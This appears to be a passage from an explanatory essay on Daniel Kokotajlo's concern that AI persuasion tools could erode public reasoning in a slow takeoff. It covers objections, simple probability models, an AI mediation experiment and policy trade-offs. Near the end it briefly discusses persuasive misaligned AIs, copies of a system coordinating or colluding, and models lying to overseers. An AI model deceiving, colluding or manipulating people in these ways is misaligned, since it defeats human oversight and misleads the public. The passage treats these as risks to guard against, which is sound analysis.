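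Kokotajlo thought it possible but not probable that the truth would win more often if every side had powerful tools for making arguments. He doubted it because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to have had that effect. But internet users in 2020 could not ask a chatbot to explain a bill or check a rumour. Later evidence is mixed, since chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

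He also suggested that people might make the truth win in some fields by setting the rules of debate. That idea has held up better, judging by how much an accuracy rule limited GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories. If popular assistants all followed such a rule, the public would be much more likely to become better informed.

### Is this about AI, or about which values spread?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post questioned whether the problem was really about AI. The commenter argued that in any society some values are more "attractive", meaning that they spread more easily. A new technology changes which values are attractive, but usually not by much, so the values that win should mostly be familiar. Nobody could use persuasion tools to make humanity devote itself to paperclips, because rivals promoting more appealing values would beat them. The commenter also pointed out that few people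 worry about education, although it too makes people better at arguing.

Kokotajlo agreed that the problem was about how ideas compete, and that persuasion tools change the conditions of that competition. But he doubted that attractive ideas would be good ones. Experience can at least correct some false beliefs about the world. Someone who thinks a bridge will hold may find out he is wrong, but nothing similar happens to someone with bad values. Even so, Kokotajlo noted, plenty of false beliefs are attractive.

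They also disagreed about whether ideas adapt quickly enough. Suppose that technology changes the conditions of public debate by one unit a year, and that people's habits and norms close a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The gap settles where the two rates balance:

gap = yearly change / share closed each year = 1 / 0.1 = 10

If technology changes ten times as fast and people adapt only twice as fast, the gap settles at 10 / 0.2 = 50. If both speed up equally, it stays at 10. Kokotajlo accepted that ideas now spread faster too, but wasn't convinced they could keep up in a slow takeoff. Nobody has measured either rate, so the model shows only that the disagreement depends on how much adaptation speeds up relative to technology.

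The commenter did see a reason for caution, which is that changes in values may be irreversible because people who adopt new values have no wish to restore the old ones. A false belief about vaccines can be harmful, but people who hold it still want to be healthy, which gives them a reason to correct it. A society that had stopped caring about some group of people might see nothing to correct.

### Why a small deterioration could matter in a slow takeoff

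Kokotajlo thought that even a small decline in collective epistemics would matter, because society would become worse at noticing and solving problems just when AI was creating new ones. Governments and companies might have only a few years to agree on how to test powerful systems or when to delay them. Clarke compared the danger to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they did not trust public health advice.

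The length of time available makes a large difference. Suppose that a society has a 20% chance each year of agreeing on an effective response to some danger, and that worse public debate lowers this to 15%:

| Time available | Chance of agreement at 20% a year | Chance of agreement at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 5 years | 67% | 56% |
| 30 years | 99.9% | 99.2% |

A decline in collective epistemics does the most harm when the society has an intermediate amount of time to act, as in a slow takeoff. With only a month, the society will almost certainly fail whether or not its epistemics decline, and with 30 years it will almost certainly succeed in both cases.

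Kokotajlo warned that a decline in collective epistemics only among the people working on AI risk, or those they hope to influence, would be almost as bad as a general decline. A few thousand engineers, officials and executives may make many of the important decisions. Many of them use AI all day, and a change in their opinions would not show up in a national poll.

However, someone in another online discussion of the threat argued that solving the persuasion problem might not help much. If AI persuasion contributed to a catastrophe, that would suggest society was very bad at coordinating, so some other problem would probably have caused one anyway. This is a good reason not to treat persuasion as the only obstacle. But it assumes that the ability to coordinate is fairly fixed, whereas Kokotajlo's concern was that persuasion tools could reduce it.

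Agreement can fail even when public reasoning is sound. Two companies may both understand that a race is dangerous and still continue, because neither trusts the other to stop. Better debate would help them only if it led to inspections or laws that made stopping safe.

### Could the same tools help people agree?

AI may also improve coordination. In experiments published in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups of people in Britain gave their opinions on divisive issues. A language model then wrote statements intended to win the whole group's support and revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

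The system chose its statements by predicting how much each member would like them. Other models choose persuasive replies in a similar way, so the same kind of tool can bring people together or push them towards a conclusion. Agreement also doesn't prove a group is right, because a mediator could win everyone's support with a vague statement that leaves out an important danger.

Still, an effect of this kind could more than offset the decline in the table above. If AI mediation raised the yearly chance of agreement from 15% to 25%, the chance of agreement within five years would be 76%, higher than before the decline. Nobody has shown an improvement of that size in real negotiations. But Kokotajlo's claim is about the net effect of AI on a society's ability to solve problems, so experiments that measure only persuasion can't settle it.

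### What each outcome would mean for policy

A measure that protects against one of these outcomes can make another more likely:

| Main concern | Measures it favours | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger ideologies | Equal access to tools; protection of members' data | More persuasion from every side |
| Isolation | Shared sources; schools that teach opposing views | Parents may see them as indoctrination |
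| General distrust | Ways to prove that recordings are real | People may dismiss real evidence that lacks proof |
| Dependence on a few AIs | Competing assistants; independent audits | People may choose the one that agrees with them |
| Missing out on accurate AI | Accuracy rules; free access to good assistants | Greater dependence on whoever sets the rules |

Data protection is on the list because Kokotajlo expected a community's chat logs and emails to become more valuable. The community's leaders could use them to strengthen members' loyalty, and a rival who stole them could use them to win members over.

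For governments that rely on AI, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends having competing systems check each other and avoiding large shared memories through which copies of one system could coordinate. It also recommends that outside researchers publicise cases where models lie. Competition would not be enough by itself, because the systems might collude, or a politician who saw them disagree might believe his favourite.

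Independent tests of accuracy would help in most of these cases. They would show distrustful people which assistants deserve some trust, and show dependent people where their assistant tends to be wrong. They would do less for isolated communities, which might reject the testers too.

Timing may matter as much as the choice of measure. Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return, after which whoever controlled the most persuasive AI could also take over any attempt to certify which systems were truthful. If people relied on accurate assistants by then, those assistants could help protect them. She therefore wanted developers to build truthful systems, and the public to adopt and trust them, before persuasion became too powerful.
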